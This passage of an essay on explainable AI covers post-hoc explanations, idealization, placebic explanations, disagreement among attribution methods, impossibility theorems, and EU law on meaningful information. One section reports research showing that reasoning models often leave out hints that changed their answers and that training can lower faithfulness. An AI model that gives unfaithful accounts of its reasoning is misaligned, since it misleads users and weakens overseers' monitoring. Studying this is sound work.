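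Her other argument applies even to a surrogate that never gets an output wrong. A model might use age and criminal history to predict whether a released prisoner will be arrested again. In the data Rudin has seen, both are correlated with race. A surrogate could therefore predict the model's outputs fairly well with the rule "this person is predicted to be arrested because they are black", although the model never uses race.

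Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica may have mistaken a pattern in the scores of COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use in bail and parole decisions, for evidence of how the tool works. ProPublica fitted a linear model that included race to the scores and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. According to Rudin, COMPAS may depend on race only through age and criminal history. The pattern could still be a reason to object to the tool, but a judge who looked for race among its inputs might not find it. Rudin suggests calling such results "summaries of predictions" or "trends", which would keep the information without implying that it describes how the model works.

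A true explanation can still be inadequate. Rudin shows two heatmaps for one photograph of a dog, one marking the evidence that it shows a Siberian husky and the other the evidence that it shows a transverse flute. The heatmaps look essentially the same. Each may correctly mark the parts of the photograph that the network uses, but neither shows why the network would assign one label rather than the other.

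### The charge of insincerity

Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"*, put the complaint in moral terms. They call post-hoc explanations "insincere-by-design", though they say they don't mean to treat an algorithm as a person. In their example, a man's date tells him he is exactly the kind of person she wants, except that she won't date men under six feet. A month later he learns she is seriously dating someone who is 5'8". The reason she gave was consistent with everything he knew at the time, but it can't have been the real one.

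A wrong explanation can harm the person who relies on it, as Babic and Cohen show with invented data on 150 law-school applicants. They train a small neural network to decide whom to admit based on college grades and an admission test score, then approximate the network with a straight line. The two agree almost perfectly near the average applicant, but an applicant with a very high test score of 175 would conclude from the line that a grade average of about 3.0 is enough, when the network requires at least 3.4.

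Defenders of methods like LIME would reply that this applicant should get her own line, fitted to cases near hers. Babic and Cohen think this makes things worse, because a school that gives every applicant a different explanation isn't revealing the boundary it applied to all of them.

An explanation can differ from one applicant to the next and still be sincere, provided that nobody presents a local result as a general policy. A correct report of a curve's slope at one point doesn't become false because the slope is different elsewhere. The woman in the story misled her date by stating a general rule that she didn't follow. If she had told him only that his height had put her off, her later choice would be puzzling but wouldn't prove her wrong.

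### Useful falsehoods

Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, defends post-hoc methods even where they are inaccurate. He calls the charge against them the rationalization objection and sets it out like this:

1. Post-hoc explanations consist of models that don't compute the same function as the black box.
2. They are also imperfectly faithful, so they sometimes give different outputs.
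3. If both of these things are true of an explanation, it probably doesn't provide a significant degree of understanding.
4. So post-hoc explanations don't provide a significant degree of understanding.

Fleisher accepts the first two premises and denies the third, because scientific models have the same two faults. The ideal gas law, *PV* = *nRT*, relates the pressure and volume of a gas to its amount and temperature (*R* is a constant). It treats the molecules as if they took up almost no space and didn't attract each other, but no real molecules are like this. The van der Waals equation corrects for this and is accurate in more circumstances. But a student who learns only the simpler law still understands something about gases.

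His other example departs further from the truth. Vampire bats have to feed every night, and a bat that has found blood will share it with one that hasn't. Biologists explain how this could have evolved with a model of repeated exchanges between two bats. The model assumes an infinite population that reproduces asexually. These assumptions leave out the effects of chance and genetic mixing, which are real but make it harder to see that sharing benefits a bat in the long run if other bats share in return.

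Scientists call such deliberate misrepresentations idealizations. Fleisher lists three benefits of idealizations that also help to distinguish them from plain mistakes, and he finds all three in LIME:

- They simplify. LIME replaces a network with a weighted sum that a person could work out on paper.
- They flag what makes no difference, by giving it an obviously false value. The gas law sets the attraction between molecules to zero, and LIME greys out the parts of a picture that don't matter.
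- They focus on one pattern among many. LIME looks at small changes to the inputs, which are the ones an applicant is most likely to be able to make.

He doesn't claim these signs are conclusive. It is easy to invent a simple but false model, so a surrogate also has to predict the black box's outputs well.

The comparison between explanations of algorithms and idealizations in physics is weakest on whether people can tell that something has been simplified. A physicist knows that molecules attract each other, so she recognises a model that sets this attraction to zero as a simplification. An applicant who sees a chart with no bar for missed payments will probably conclude that the software ignores them. The chart therefore misinforms her unless someone tells her how to read it, though an engineer would recognise the omission as an idealization.

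Fleisher defends inaccurate models, but he makes an exception for people who lose a loan, a job or their freedom because of a decision. He thinks they are owed what he calls a normative explanation, meaning the moral reasons for their treatment, and that those reasons must be true. His example is a refused loan. A lender that tells an applicant her income was too low, when it based the decision on something else, has failed to respect her right to an explanation.

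*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) proposes a condition called "bounded factivity", which is truth within limits that the explainer acknowledges. The qualified two-year rule is a good example. Oh focuses on scientists who use a model to learn about nature. For example, a medical researcher might see from an attribution that a diagnostic model relies heavily on one measurement, guess at a biological mechanism, and test the guess on patients. Even if the attribution was wrong about the model, the test may still show whether the guess was right about the disease.

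The applicant can't use this defence, because she is asking about the lender's software itself. Oh further limits the defence to methods that do better than chance. He cites Bilodeau and colleagues, who found that many popular post-hoc methods do no better than random attribution, while methods designed for a specific task can be reliable.

Oh's argument relies partly on human experts. Studies by Bilalić and colleagues found that where experts direct their attention often differs from the reasoning they report. We trust these experts anyway because they are usually right, and Oh thinks we could trust post-hoc methods on similar grounds. But an expert's record of good decisions only gives us reason to trust her decisions. To trust her account of how she made them, we would need a record of her accounts being accurate.

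### When an idealization misleads

Suppose the lender's software also adds 0.01 points for each year an applicant has held a bank account, but the published formula omits this. The published formula is then false. If the applicant has had an account for ten years, her real score is 4.1, not 4. But the lender still refuses her for the reasons the formula suggests, and the formula gives the wrong decision only for applicants it scores just below the bar.

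The two-year rule leaves out missed payments, each of which lowers the score by three points, so it gets her neighbour's result wrong. If she relies on the rule herself, waits a year and misses another payment in the meantime, she will score 6 − 6 + 2 = 2, and the lender will refuse her again.

An idealization is therefore useful to someone if its errors don't affect the answer to her question and she can tell roughly when they would. The ideal gas law meets both conditions for most students, because physicists know the circumstances in which it fails. The unqualified two-year rule meets the first condition for an applicant who asks only what would have changed this year's result, but not for one who asks about her neighbour. It doesn't meet the second condition for either applicant, because neither can tell when the rule's errors would affect her answer.

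This standard allows for context because the person's question determines which errors matter. But whether a particular error changes the answer is a fact about the software, even if the explanation satisfies the applicant.

The two sides are therefore closer than they first appear. Fleisher defends LIME by arguing that the inputs it picks out really do affect the output. If it picked out the wrong ones, he would have no reason to call the result an idealization. Someone who insists on factivity can say that an idealized explanation explains only through what it gets right. On either view, the two-year rule helps explain the refusal only because it contains the truth that the lender would have approved the applicant with one more year in her job, which the lender could have told her directly.

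### An empty reason at the photocopier

The inspector can't find false or empty explanations by asking applicants whether they were satisfied, because people don't reliably reject such explanations. The usual evidence is the copying-machine experiment that Gilpin and colleagues cite. In *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action*, Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978) approached 120 adults who were about to use a copier at the City University of New York and asked to go first. The favour counted as small if the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the other person, and large if the experimenter had more. Some people heard only the request, while others also heard either a real reason or a "placebic" one, which had the form of a reason but contained no information.

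| Request to use the machine | Agreed to a small favour | Agreed to a large favour |
|---|---|---|
| No reason | 60% of 15 people | 24% of 25 |
| "because I have to make copies" | 93% of 15 | 24% of 25 |
| "because I'm in a rush" | 94% of 16 | 42% of 24 |

The empty reason worked as well as the real one for a small favour, but no better than giving no reason for a large one. Langer and colleagues conclude that people become attentive when a request inconveniences them. (The real reason's advantage for large favours fell just short of statistical significance.) A refused loan is more like the large favour, so the experiment offers little evidence that an applicant would accept a letter that gives an empty reason.

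The groups were also small, and one of the two experimenters knew the hypothesis. *Mindlessness or mindfulness* (1984) describes four further studies, two of which, with 42 and 96 people at copying machines, failed to reproduce the result. In another, people were less willing to give way to someone who didn't want to wait than to someone who felt really sick, which suggests that they listened to the reason.

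The copier case also differs from the loan case because nobody at the copier had asked why. Moreover, letting someone go first isn't the same as believing that they have explained something.

### Empty and misleading explanations from software

In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, Eiband, Buschek and colleagues later tested placebic explanations with an AI prototype that recommends food. They gave 30 people the prototype with no explanation, a placebic one or a real one, and report that placebic explanations may produce levels of trust similar to those from real explanations. With about ten people in each group, though, the study could easily have missed a difference.

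Other studies have found different effects. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) reviews several, including one in which placebic explanations strongly increased agreement with an AI classifier and another in which they increased trust only when people thought the explanation came from a human. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people to guess whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest, and gave some of them plausible explanations that didn't match how the AI had reached its prediction. Participants tended to follow their own intuition, and those who saw these explanations were less likely to go along with the AI.

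*How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019) tested classifiers of high, medium and very low accuracy, with faithful explanations, random ones or none. Explanations didn't raise reported trust in any condition, and they lowered it for the most accurate classifier. People distrusted the least accurate classifier whatever explanation they saw.

In *How do I fool you?* (2019), 41 domain experts judged whether they would trust a black box. Those who saw the model itself found it untrustworthy, but two of the explanations shown to other experts led them to trust it. Whether race and gender appeared in the explanation seemed to matter most. The experts who trusted the model were right to check for these, but the explanations misled them about whether the model used them.

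People are harder to satisfy than the copier experiment suggests, but the explanations that satisfy them aren't always true. An expert can reject an empty explanation just by reading it, but can't tell that a specific, plausible one is false without comparing it with the model.

Giving people a task reveals more about an explanation than asking whether they are satisfied with it. *Beyond Satisfaction* follows an earlier study by the same researchers, in which people who received usable advice on chess puzzles did better on tests than those who received placebic explanations. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants judge whether an AI's answer is correct, with a bonus to encourage careful evaluation. Since the experimenters know the right answers, they can separate deserved trust from false trust.

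### Language models that explain themselves

A language model could take over the loan officer's whole conversation, since it can answer follow-up questions, adapt to the listener and supply a reason for anything. Many recent models also write a chain of thought, a passage of reasoning before the final answer. It looks like a record of how the model reached its answer, and researchers have been testing whether it is one.

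A common test of whether an explanation is true uses hints. Suppose a model reads the applicant's file and recommends approval. A researcher then adds a note that a senior manager would refuse her, and the model recommends refusal. If the model's explanation mentions only her short time in the job, it has left out the note, which changed the decision. The researcher can detect this omission without knowing how the model works internally.

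The most cited result comes from Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) summarises it as showing that reasoning models reveal their use of a hint in only 1 to 20 per cent of cases. The same paper reports much higher figures from a 2026 study by Young, who tested 12 models with public parameters. Faithfulness ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent, and a model's training method predicted it better than its size did.

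*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) separates the chain of thought from the answer that a user normally reads. It covers 12 such models and 10,506 cases in which a misleading hint influenced the answer:

| Where the text acknowledged the hint | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Only in the chain of thought | 55.4% |
| In both (the remainder) | 32.3% |
| Only in the answer | 0.5% |
| In neither | 11.8% |

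The hint was acknowledged in almost 88 per cent of the chains of thought but in only about a third of the answers. In the loan case, an inspector who could read the reasoning would usually find the manager's note, but the applicant usually wouldn't hear about it.

These figures don't show that models became more truthful between 2025 and 2026, because the studies used different models, and the last one found large differences between models and between types of hint. *Lie to Me* (2026) similarly concludes from earlier research that faithfulness depends on the task and the structure of the reasoning as well as the model. It describes one study that found reasoning models substantially more faithful than ordinary ones, but that study used only hints that appealed to the user's opinion. It also reports that chains of thought are often unfaithful without any planted hint.

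Hint tests can also miss inaccuracies, because a chain of thought may mention the hint but misstate how much it mattered. Researchers therefore also cut the reasoning short, insert a mistake or reword it, and see whether the answer changes. If the answer stays the same after they corrupt a step, it probably didn't depend on that step. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* cites a study in which steps stopped having any influence on the answer once 70 to 85 per cent of the chain was complete.

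Training can make the problem worse. The same paper cites evidence that a standard method, which rewards a model only for correct answers, lowered faithfulness by 10 to 14 points without lowering accuracy. This is not surprising, since the reward does not depend on whether the model gives a true account of how it reached its answer.

Outsiders still can't easily compare the leading commercial models on faithfulness. According to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), no leading developer reports a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests. Anthropic and OpenAI publish some results but measure faithfulness differently, and Google DeepMind's safety reports don't cover it systematically. The paper suggests that an outside evaluation of 18 models by Mayne and colleagues could offer a way to compare them.

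### What each view can do about false answers

For people who want a definition first, these results are a reason to include truth as a requirement. A fluent but unfaithful answer might seem to meet Köhl's definition, which requires only understanding. Verma and colleagues avoid this problem by requiring assessments to be accurate. The variation in the results also supports the complaint that researchers use one word for different things, since a model can mention a hint even when its answer doesn't depend on any of the reasoning around it.

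Theories of explanation in the philosophy of science already require an explanation to be true, and the hint test closely fits Woodward's theory. The researcher changes one input, the hint, and the output changes, so a generalization that ignores the hint is wrong about this case. Erasmus and colleagues' theory can also be used to identify what is missing when a language model gives a plausible reason for its output, since the model may not have derived that reason from a fuller explanation.

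Requiring explanations to be true would challenge Capone and Bertolaso's view the most, because they would accept a post-hoc explanation that convinces us. A language model's explanation can be convincing, responsive and clear while leaving out what drove the answer. But Capone and Bertolaso could add a truth condition and still treat explanation as description, because descriptions can be wrong. A person who calls a green door red has described it badly even if the listener believes her. Van Fraassen treats explanation as conversational, and on his account the speaker still claims that the answer is true. Capone and Bertolaso could do the same and keep most of their view, but they would have to give up the idea that an explanation qualifies as one because the user knows what to do with it.

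People who accept several kinds of explanation can require each kind to be true of something different. If a language model is asked to prove a theorem, a reader can check the proof line by line, and it only has to be mathematically correct, whether or not the model found it that way. Likewise, a doctor may want good reasons for a diagnosis more than an account of how the software reached it. Such justifications can be sound even when the model's chain of thought is unfaithful to how it reached its answer.

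The applicant could also receive a sound justification. But if the manager's note turned an approval into a refusal, she could not know there was a note to object to.

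## Whether explanations can be required and tested without a definition

If the define-first view is right, people who go ahead without a definition of "explanation" should run into trouble that a definition would have prevented. Researchers have compared and tested explanations for years without an agreed definition, and courts have ordered companies to provide them, so we can look at what went wrong.

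### Why explanation methods disagree

Explanation methods are known to contradict each other. Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022). Of these, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. Nearly all thought the numbers from different methods were not directly comparable. They objected when two methods picked different top features, ordered them differently, or disagreed about whether a feature counted for or against the prediction. One had seen two explanations of the same loan denial disagree about whether a bankruptcy counted towards the denial or against it.

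Krishna and colleagues then ran six methods on data about criminal defendants, German loan applicants, news articles and photographs. One of their measures was rank correlation, which is 1 if two methods rank the features in the same order and −1 if they rank them in reverse order. For a neural network trained on the defendants' data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative correlations on several defendants. On news articles, most pairs gave the same rank to fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words. On photographs, LIME and a version of SHAP agreed closely on which regions mattered (0.90), but two gradient methods, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, had almost no correlation on individual pixels (0.001).

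The lender's formula suggests one reason for this. Here are three correct attributions for the refused applicant:

| Method | What the numbers measure | Income | Missed payments | Years in the job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Points per unit of the input | 2 | −3 | 1 |
| Gradient × Input | Points compared with an input of zero | 6 | −3 | 1 |
| SHAP | Points compared with the average applicant | −2 | −1.5 | −3 |

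Each method gives a different input the largest number. The gradient and SHAP put the three inputs in exactly opposite orders, so their rank correlation is −1, the worst possible score, yet neither has made a mistake. (The gradient's order even depends on the units. With income in thousands, its weight becomes 0.2 and income drops from second place to last.)

This also fits a pattern that Krishna and colleagues found in the data on defendants. The gradient consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over nearby inputs, and Gradient × Input agreed with Integrated Gradients, but methods from different pairs strongly disagreed. The first pair measures how steeply the output changes with the input, while the second measures how much an input contributed compared with a reference.

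Krishna and colleagues also showed 25 researchers and practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86 per cent of the responses, people used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing their favourite method, or didn't know what to do. But the question didn't specify a purpose for the explanation. Someone choosing between the gradient and SHAP for the refused applicant would first have to know whether she wants to raise her score or to see how she differs from other applicants.

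Later work mostly supports this diagnosis. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) attributes the disagreements less to noise than to differences in what the methods are mathematically designed to do. It also cites an 84 per cent figure from a "large practitioner study", but in Krishna and colleagues' 2022 paper that figure represents 21 people. Sarpong and Commey think it usually makes no sense to ask which of two conflicting attributions is correct. They propose a checklist for researchers to report choices such as the reference and which cases count as nearby.

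*GRANITE* (2026) defines disagreement more narrowly. Two explanations disagree only if they concern the same model behaviour and the same kind of influence but differ in how they treat missing inputs or divide up the joint effects of several inputs.

How an analyst fills in a missing input can make a large difference to an explanation. Suppose applicants with one missed payment and one year in the job earn 32,000 on average, while applicants in general earn 40,000. To find what the refused applicant's income of 30,000 contributed, an analyst compares her score with the score she would get if her income were unknown. If the analyst uses the general average in its place, her income contributes −2 points. If the analyst uses the average for people otherwise like her, it contributes −0.4. This counts as a disagreement under GRANITE's definition, but it seems to involve two questions, one about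 applicants in general and one about applicants who resemble her.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) instead trains models so that explanation methods agree more about them. That may help an engineer who uses several methods as rough checks, but agreement is reassuring only if the methods measure the same thing. The gradient and SHAP values of the lender's formula measure different things, so there is no reason to redesign the formula just to make them rank the inputs in the same order.

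A defender of the define-first view could fairly blame some of this confusion on the failure to define "feature attribution", since an exact definition would include the reference and the treatment of missing inputs. But the field would then need a definition for each question, and none of them would have to mention explanation. Defining the aim also doesn't always determine the answer. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) points out that even counterfactual methods, which Moshkovitz and colleagues praise for their precise aim, give different answers for the same case because they measure the smallest change differently.

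### What an attribution can't tell the applicant

Even someone who has chosen an attribution method and understands its reference may use it to answer the wrong question. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove this for methods with two properties:

- Completeness: the attributions add up to the difference between the model's output for this person and its output for the reference (or its average output, if there are many references).
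- Linearity: if the model just adds up a separate function of each input, an input's attribution depends only on its own function.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties, and people often treat them as more dependable for that reason.

Suppose two lenders score applicants only on years in the job, and both give 4 points to someone with one year and 7 points to someone with ten. If the person with ten years is the reference, completeness requires an attribution of 4 − 7 = −3 to the one-year applicant's time in the job at both lenders. At the first lender, the score rises by a third of a point each year. At the second, it falls to 3 at two years and then starts to climb. The applicant gets the same −3 from both lenders, even though waiting a year would raise her score at the first and lower it at the second.

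Bilodeau and colleagues show that such pairs always exist if the models are flexible enough, as moderately large neural networks are. An analyst can keep a model's behaviour near the applicant fixed and still produce any attribution by changing its behaviour further away. The lender's own formula is too simple for this because it is a straight line and can't dip.

They state the result in terms of a test that uses only the attribution to decide between two possibilities, for example whether more of an input would raise or lower the output. The test's sensitivity is the lowest rate at which it detects one possibility in any model where that possibility holds. Its specificity is the lowest rate at which it correctly rules that possibility out in any model where the other holds. For complete and linear methods,

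specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

Flipping a coin and ignoring the attribution gives a sensitivity and a specificity of 50 per cent each, which is already as good as this limit allows. A test with a sensitivity of 80 per cent would raise a false alarm at least 80 per cent of the time for some model.

This is a worst case, and attributions might work better on real models. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained neural networks on eight datasets, including one on credit approval. They varied one input at a time, by up to a tenth of its range, and tested whether attributions predicted how the output changed. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did much better than guessing on images.

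Others sometimes report this result too broadly. Oh cites it to claim that many popular methods do no better than random attribution, and Sarpong and Commey cite it to claim that no attribution method can have all of a small set of reasonable properties. The theorem covers complete and linear methods when they are used to infer how a model responds to changes. The −3 is a correct answer to the question of how the applicant's score compares with the reference.

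Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then, if possible, testing the model directly. An applicant who wants to know whether waiting would help doesn't need an attribution if the lender can run its software with two years in the job instead of one. This requires many runs when there are many inputs. In one of their examples, an analyst wants to know whether small changes to ten pixels affect the output of a model whose output can't change too abruptly. Detecting an effect with over 90 per cent sensitivity takes about 20,000 runs.

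Both sides can cite this advice. Bilodeau and colleagues say that "defining the end-task accurately and concretely is crucial", which is close to what Moshkovitz and colleagues mean by a definition that fits a purpose. But Bilodeau and colleagues want a definition of the task, and an engineer can ask whether a watermark on an X-ray affects the diagnosis without having a view on what an explanation is.

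Exact definitions have also helped by showing which demands nobody can meet. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) argues that when inputs are strongly correlated, no ranking of them can be all of faithful, stable and complete. Suppose a lender's applicants who miss phone bills also tend to miss rent. Two models could predict repayment equally well, one relying mainly on phone bills and the other on rent. A faithful ranking would have to change if the lender replaced one model with the other, so it wouldn't be stable. A regulator who demanded all three properties might not discover the conflict without defining them.

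### Whether anyone asks the people

Most XAI papers don't report testing their methods on people. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) found 18,254 papers on XAI. Only 253 had terms such as "human feedback" or "user interview" in the title or abstract. Suh and colleagues read these and found that 128, or 0.7 per cent of the total, had tested an explanation method on people.

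The real share is almost certainly higher. The search looked for words like "human" or "user" just before words like "test", "evaluation" or "interview", but "study" wasn't on the list, so it could miss a paper with "user study" in its abstract. Suh and colleagues say that even if their figure were too low by a factor of ten, only 7 per cent of papers would include such tests, and 7 per cent may be closer to the truth. Moshkovitz and colleagues found user studies in 11 per cent of the conference papers they analysed, and Suh and colleagues cite a survey of 300 papers in which about one in five included an evaluation of the methods with users.

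Some existing tests are poor. Thirteen of the 128 papers don't give the number of participants, and many used students in place of the doctors or pilots who were supposed to benefit. Suh and colleagues also found evaluations that amounted to asking people whether they thought something was explainable, yes or no. Participants have to supply their own definition, so the researcher can't tell whether two people who answer "yes" mean the same thing. A definition would help, and so would replacing the question with a task, such as predicting what the lender would do if the applicant had no missed payment.

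In Moshkovitz and colleagues' survey of 34 researchers and practitioners who use explanation methods, eight (23.5 per cent) said they hadn't known which method to choose, and nine (26.5 per cent) said it was unclear how to set the method's parameters. About half had chosen a method because it was easy to implement, and nearly as many because it was popular, while fewer than a third mentioned rigorous research. Even so, about three-quarters said the methods had helped them moderately or significantly. Moshkovitz and colleagues warn that satisfied users may have been more likely to respond, and that people in earlier research were enthusiastic about explanations they had misunderstood.

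A definition of "explanation" probably wouldn't have told those eight people what to choose. The respondents reported 40 different methods, and any reasonable definition would admit many of them. Their goals also differed. More than half wanted to find patterns in data and more than half wanted to debug a model, but only three mentioned complying with regulations. Someone debugging a model needs to know which methods are good at finding faults.

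Vlases and Morrison (2026), in *Addressing the Selection Problem in Explainable AI*, describe this difficulty from the user's side. Their argument is roughly as follows:

1. Different techniques answer different questions, so only some of them can resolve a particular person's uncertainty.
2. People express their uncertainty in ordinary language, but the usual software requires them, or its developer, to choose a technique.
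3. We can't assume that users know how to get from the question to the technique.
4. So people can end up with a technique that doesn't answer their question.

They call this the selection problem. The refused applicant, for example, wants to know why her neighbour got a loan, but a menu might list "SHAP" and "counterfactual". Vlases and Morrison propose having a language model read her question and choose the technique. Their example design uses Gemini 2.5 Flash to choose among four techniques for medical images.

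Vlases and Morrison report no experiment, and they ask others to find out how often users choose badly. Their support for the third step is mostly indirect. For example, they take another group's list of questions that people typically ask about AI as a sign that users can't sort these questions themselves. Their proposed remedy could also fail without the applicant noticing, because the language model might misread her question and send her a clear answer to a different one.

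Vlases and Morrison define "explanation" only as the output of an explanation technique for a given model and input. By that definition, almost anything a technique produces is an explanation, including all four of the lender's answers. They can still state the selection problem exactly, which suggests that the problem comes from an unstated question rather than a missing definition.

Stating the question isn't quite enough, however. Vlases and Morrison count a technique as adequate if it resolves the user's uncertainty, which even the two-year rule can do. An inspector would also have to require a correct answer, and she could do that without defining "explanation".

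### What the European court required

Unlike a researcher, who can pick one question and test whether an explanation answers it, a law has to cover people who haven't asked anything yet. Article 15(1)(h) of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions, and Article 22 lets them contest such decisions and ask for a person to intervene. The word "explanation" appears in Recital 71, which says people should be able to obtain an explanation of the decision. Recitals guide interpretation but aren't themselves legal requirements.

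Lawmakers define terms when they want to. The EU directive on trade secrets, for example, sets three conditions that information must meet to be a trade secret. The GDPR defines "profiling" but not "explanation" or "the logic involved".

The dispute over the €10 phone contract shows the trouble this can cause. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give the customer meaningful information. The company went to court, arguing that a trade secret meant it didn't have to say more. It had told her little beyond her score and the fact that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". In October 2019 the Federal Administrative Court decided that this information wasn't enough for her to understand the score.

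She then asked the City of Vienna to enforce that decision. The city refused on the grounds that the company had already met its obligation, although the company had provided nothing new since the decision. So two public bodies had looked at the same information and disagreed about whether it was meaningful.

When she challenged the refusal, another court had to work out what exactly the company should do. It appointed an expert, who listed the minimum:

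- the personal data that went into the score
- the mathematical formula
- the value that the company had assigned to her for each factor
- the ranges within which different data receive the same value

The expert also wanted the customer to receive a list of scores that the company had calculated by the same rule over a year, so that she could check whether the information was accurate. For the refused loan applicant, this would mean getting the formula, her own points and enough other cases to test whether the lender really used that formula.

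The Court of Justice of the European Union answered in February 2025, more than five years after the first ruling. The company must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied" so that the customer can understand which data the company used and how. A company that claims a trade secret must give the disputed information to the supervisory authority or a court, which then weighs the interests on both sides.

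The lender is imaginary, so no court has ruled on its four answers, but the test seems to sort them like this:

| Answer | Describes what the software did? | Shows which data it used, and how? | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula | Yes | Yes, for someone who can follow it | Not enough if the lender merely sends it; probably enough with her sum worked out in words |
| Attribution against the average | Not directly, because the software never compares her with the average | Which data, but not clearly how | Probably not enough |
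| Counterfactuals | Partly | Which data, and something about how | Useful, but probably in need of a short description of the scoring |
| Two-year rule | No | No, it leaves out income and missed payments | Not enough |

A letter that combined the formula with a counterfactual would have a good chance of passing: "We gave you 6 points for your income and 1 for your year in the job, and took off 3 for a missed payment. That makes 4, and we require 5. Without the missed payment you would have had 7." The letter is short, and the applicant can see at once if the lender has her income wrong.

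The words "actually applied" mean that the explanation has to be true. A plausible account that the lender made up afterwards would fail the test, however well the applicant understood it. The test also requires a good deal of judgement, because the judges don't specify how much an ordinary person has to understand.

An earlier judgment, from 2023, about the German credit agency SCHUFA may affect who has to write the letter. The Court decided that a credit score itself counts as an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make a contract, according to the law firm Arthur Cox in *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*. An agency that sells scores to a lender could therefore have duties of its own.

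Article 86 of the EU's 2024 AI Act, whose rules take effect in stages, gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the role that a high-risk AI system played in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It covers decisions with serious effects, and the Act's list of high-risk uses includes judging creditworthiness. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it.

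The Act defines many terms, but not "explanation". Still, Article 86 identifies two things to explain, one of which is the decision as a whole. If a manager's note had led the lender to refuse someone the software would have approved, the note would presumably count as a main element of the decision.

### What a right to explanation is a right to

Elanor Taylor, in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, thinks the phrase "meaningful information" is too broad to be much use. If an inscrutable computer refused an applicant, that fact is meaningful information and in a way even answers her question about why she was refused, but it clearly isn't what she has a right to, if she has a right to anything.

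Taylor addresses this without a theory of explanation, noting that philosophers disagree about nearly every part of the subject. She says two fairly uncontroversial claims are enough: a successful explanation suits its context, and we can at least partly explain an event by naming something that made a difference to it. People may want an explanation of an automated decision to check that it was fair, to change their own circumstances, or to find out whether a system harms society. For Taylor, a satisfactory explanation identifies what made a difference, in a way that serves the person's purpose.

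In one of Taylor's examples, a bank refuses someone a mortgage because she lacks a long loan history. Knowing that may be enough if she wants to do better next time. To judge whether the rule is fair, she also needs to know why the bank uses loan history. The bank might treat it as a sign of responsible borrowing, or it might use it only because it correlates with wealth.

Taylor raises three problems for a *right* to such explanations. First, it may be impossible to find out what made the difference in a complex system. Second, an automated system has no reasons, so asking for them may make no sense. Third, companies would have to reveal far more than anyone ever expected bank managers to, which makes it harder to show that the benefits justify the burden.

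Bilodeau and colleagues' results are relevant to the first of these. An attribution may not reveal what would have changed the decision, but anyone who can run the software can change an input and see what happens. This is easy when a model has only a few inputs, so a lender with such a model could hardly claim that its system was too opaque. For a model that reads thousands of words of text, the number of possible changes is enormous, and Taylor's worry is much more serious.

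The missing reasons are a problem mainly if we look for them in the software. Someone at the lender decided to use the software and to accept a three-point penalty for a missed payment, even if an automatic procedure produced the number. Taylor allows that a system might have its company's reasons "by proxy", but replies that companies usually keep those secret too. That describes current practice well, but it is an odd objection to a right meant to make companies disclose their reasons.

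Taylor recommends judging automated systems by their outcomes instead, for example by checking whether a lender's software consistently favours the rich. A regulator can do this without understanding the software. Taylor admits it isn't clear how well this approach would serve the other purposes. It wouldn't tell an applicant whether the lender had the right figure for her income, and neither would the expert checks that Afroogh and colleagues propose.

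### How standards bodies use the word

Standards bodies write definitions for a living, so they might be expected to have settled the matter. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* in 2021. The principles are roughly these:

- Explanation: the system supplies evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes.
- Meaningful: the people it is for can understand the explanation.
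- Explanation accuracy: the explanation correctly reflects why the system produced the output, or how the system works.
- Knowledge limits: the system operates only under the conditions it was designed for, and when it is confident enough in its output.

NIST separates explanation from accuracy and from understanding. The unqualified two-year rule can therefore be a meaningful explanation even if it is inaccurate. An inspector using these principles could record that the lender had supplied an explanation and that it was inaccurate, without having to argue about whether the rule is "really" an explanation.

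The international standard on AI terminology, ISO/IEC 22989 (2022), defines "explainability" as the property of an AI system that lets it express the important factors influencing its results in a way that humans can understand. Because the definition requires that humans can understand what is expressed, a formula with three thousand terms would not make a system explainable. Under NIST's principles, the same formula could be an explanation, though not a meaningful one. A note in the standard adds that explainability is meant to answer the question "Why?" without arguing that the system did the best thing. Like Miller, the standard therefore leaves out justification, so the lender's reasons for penalising missed payments would presumably fall outside the definition, even though Taylor's mortgage applicant needs them.

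The word "factors" suits attributions particularly well, but it doesn't determine which factors are important. The three attributions of the refused applicant's score each rank a different factor first. To apply the standard, the inspector would still have to ask "important compared with what?"

The two documents therefore differ on what counts as an explanation. This needn't cause trouble, because a lender could satisfy both with an accurate letter that is easy to understand. It would matter if a contract or a law required only "an explanation" and let the lender choose the standard.

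### Definitions that arrive late

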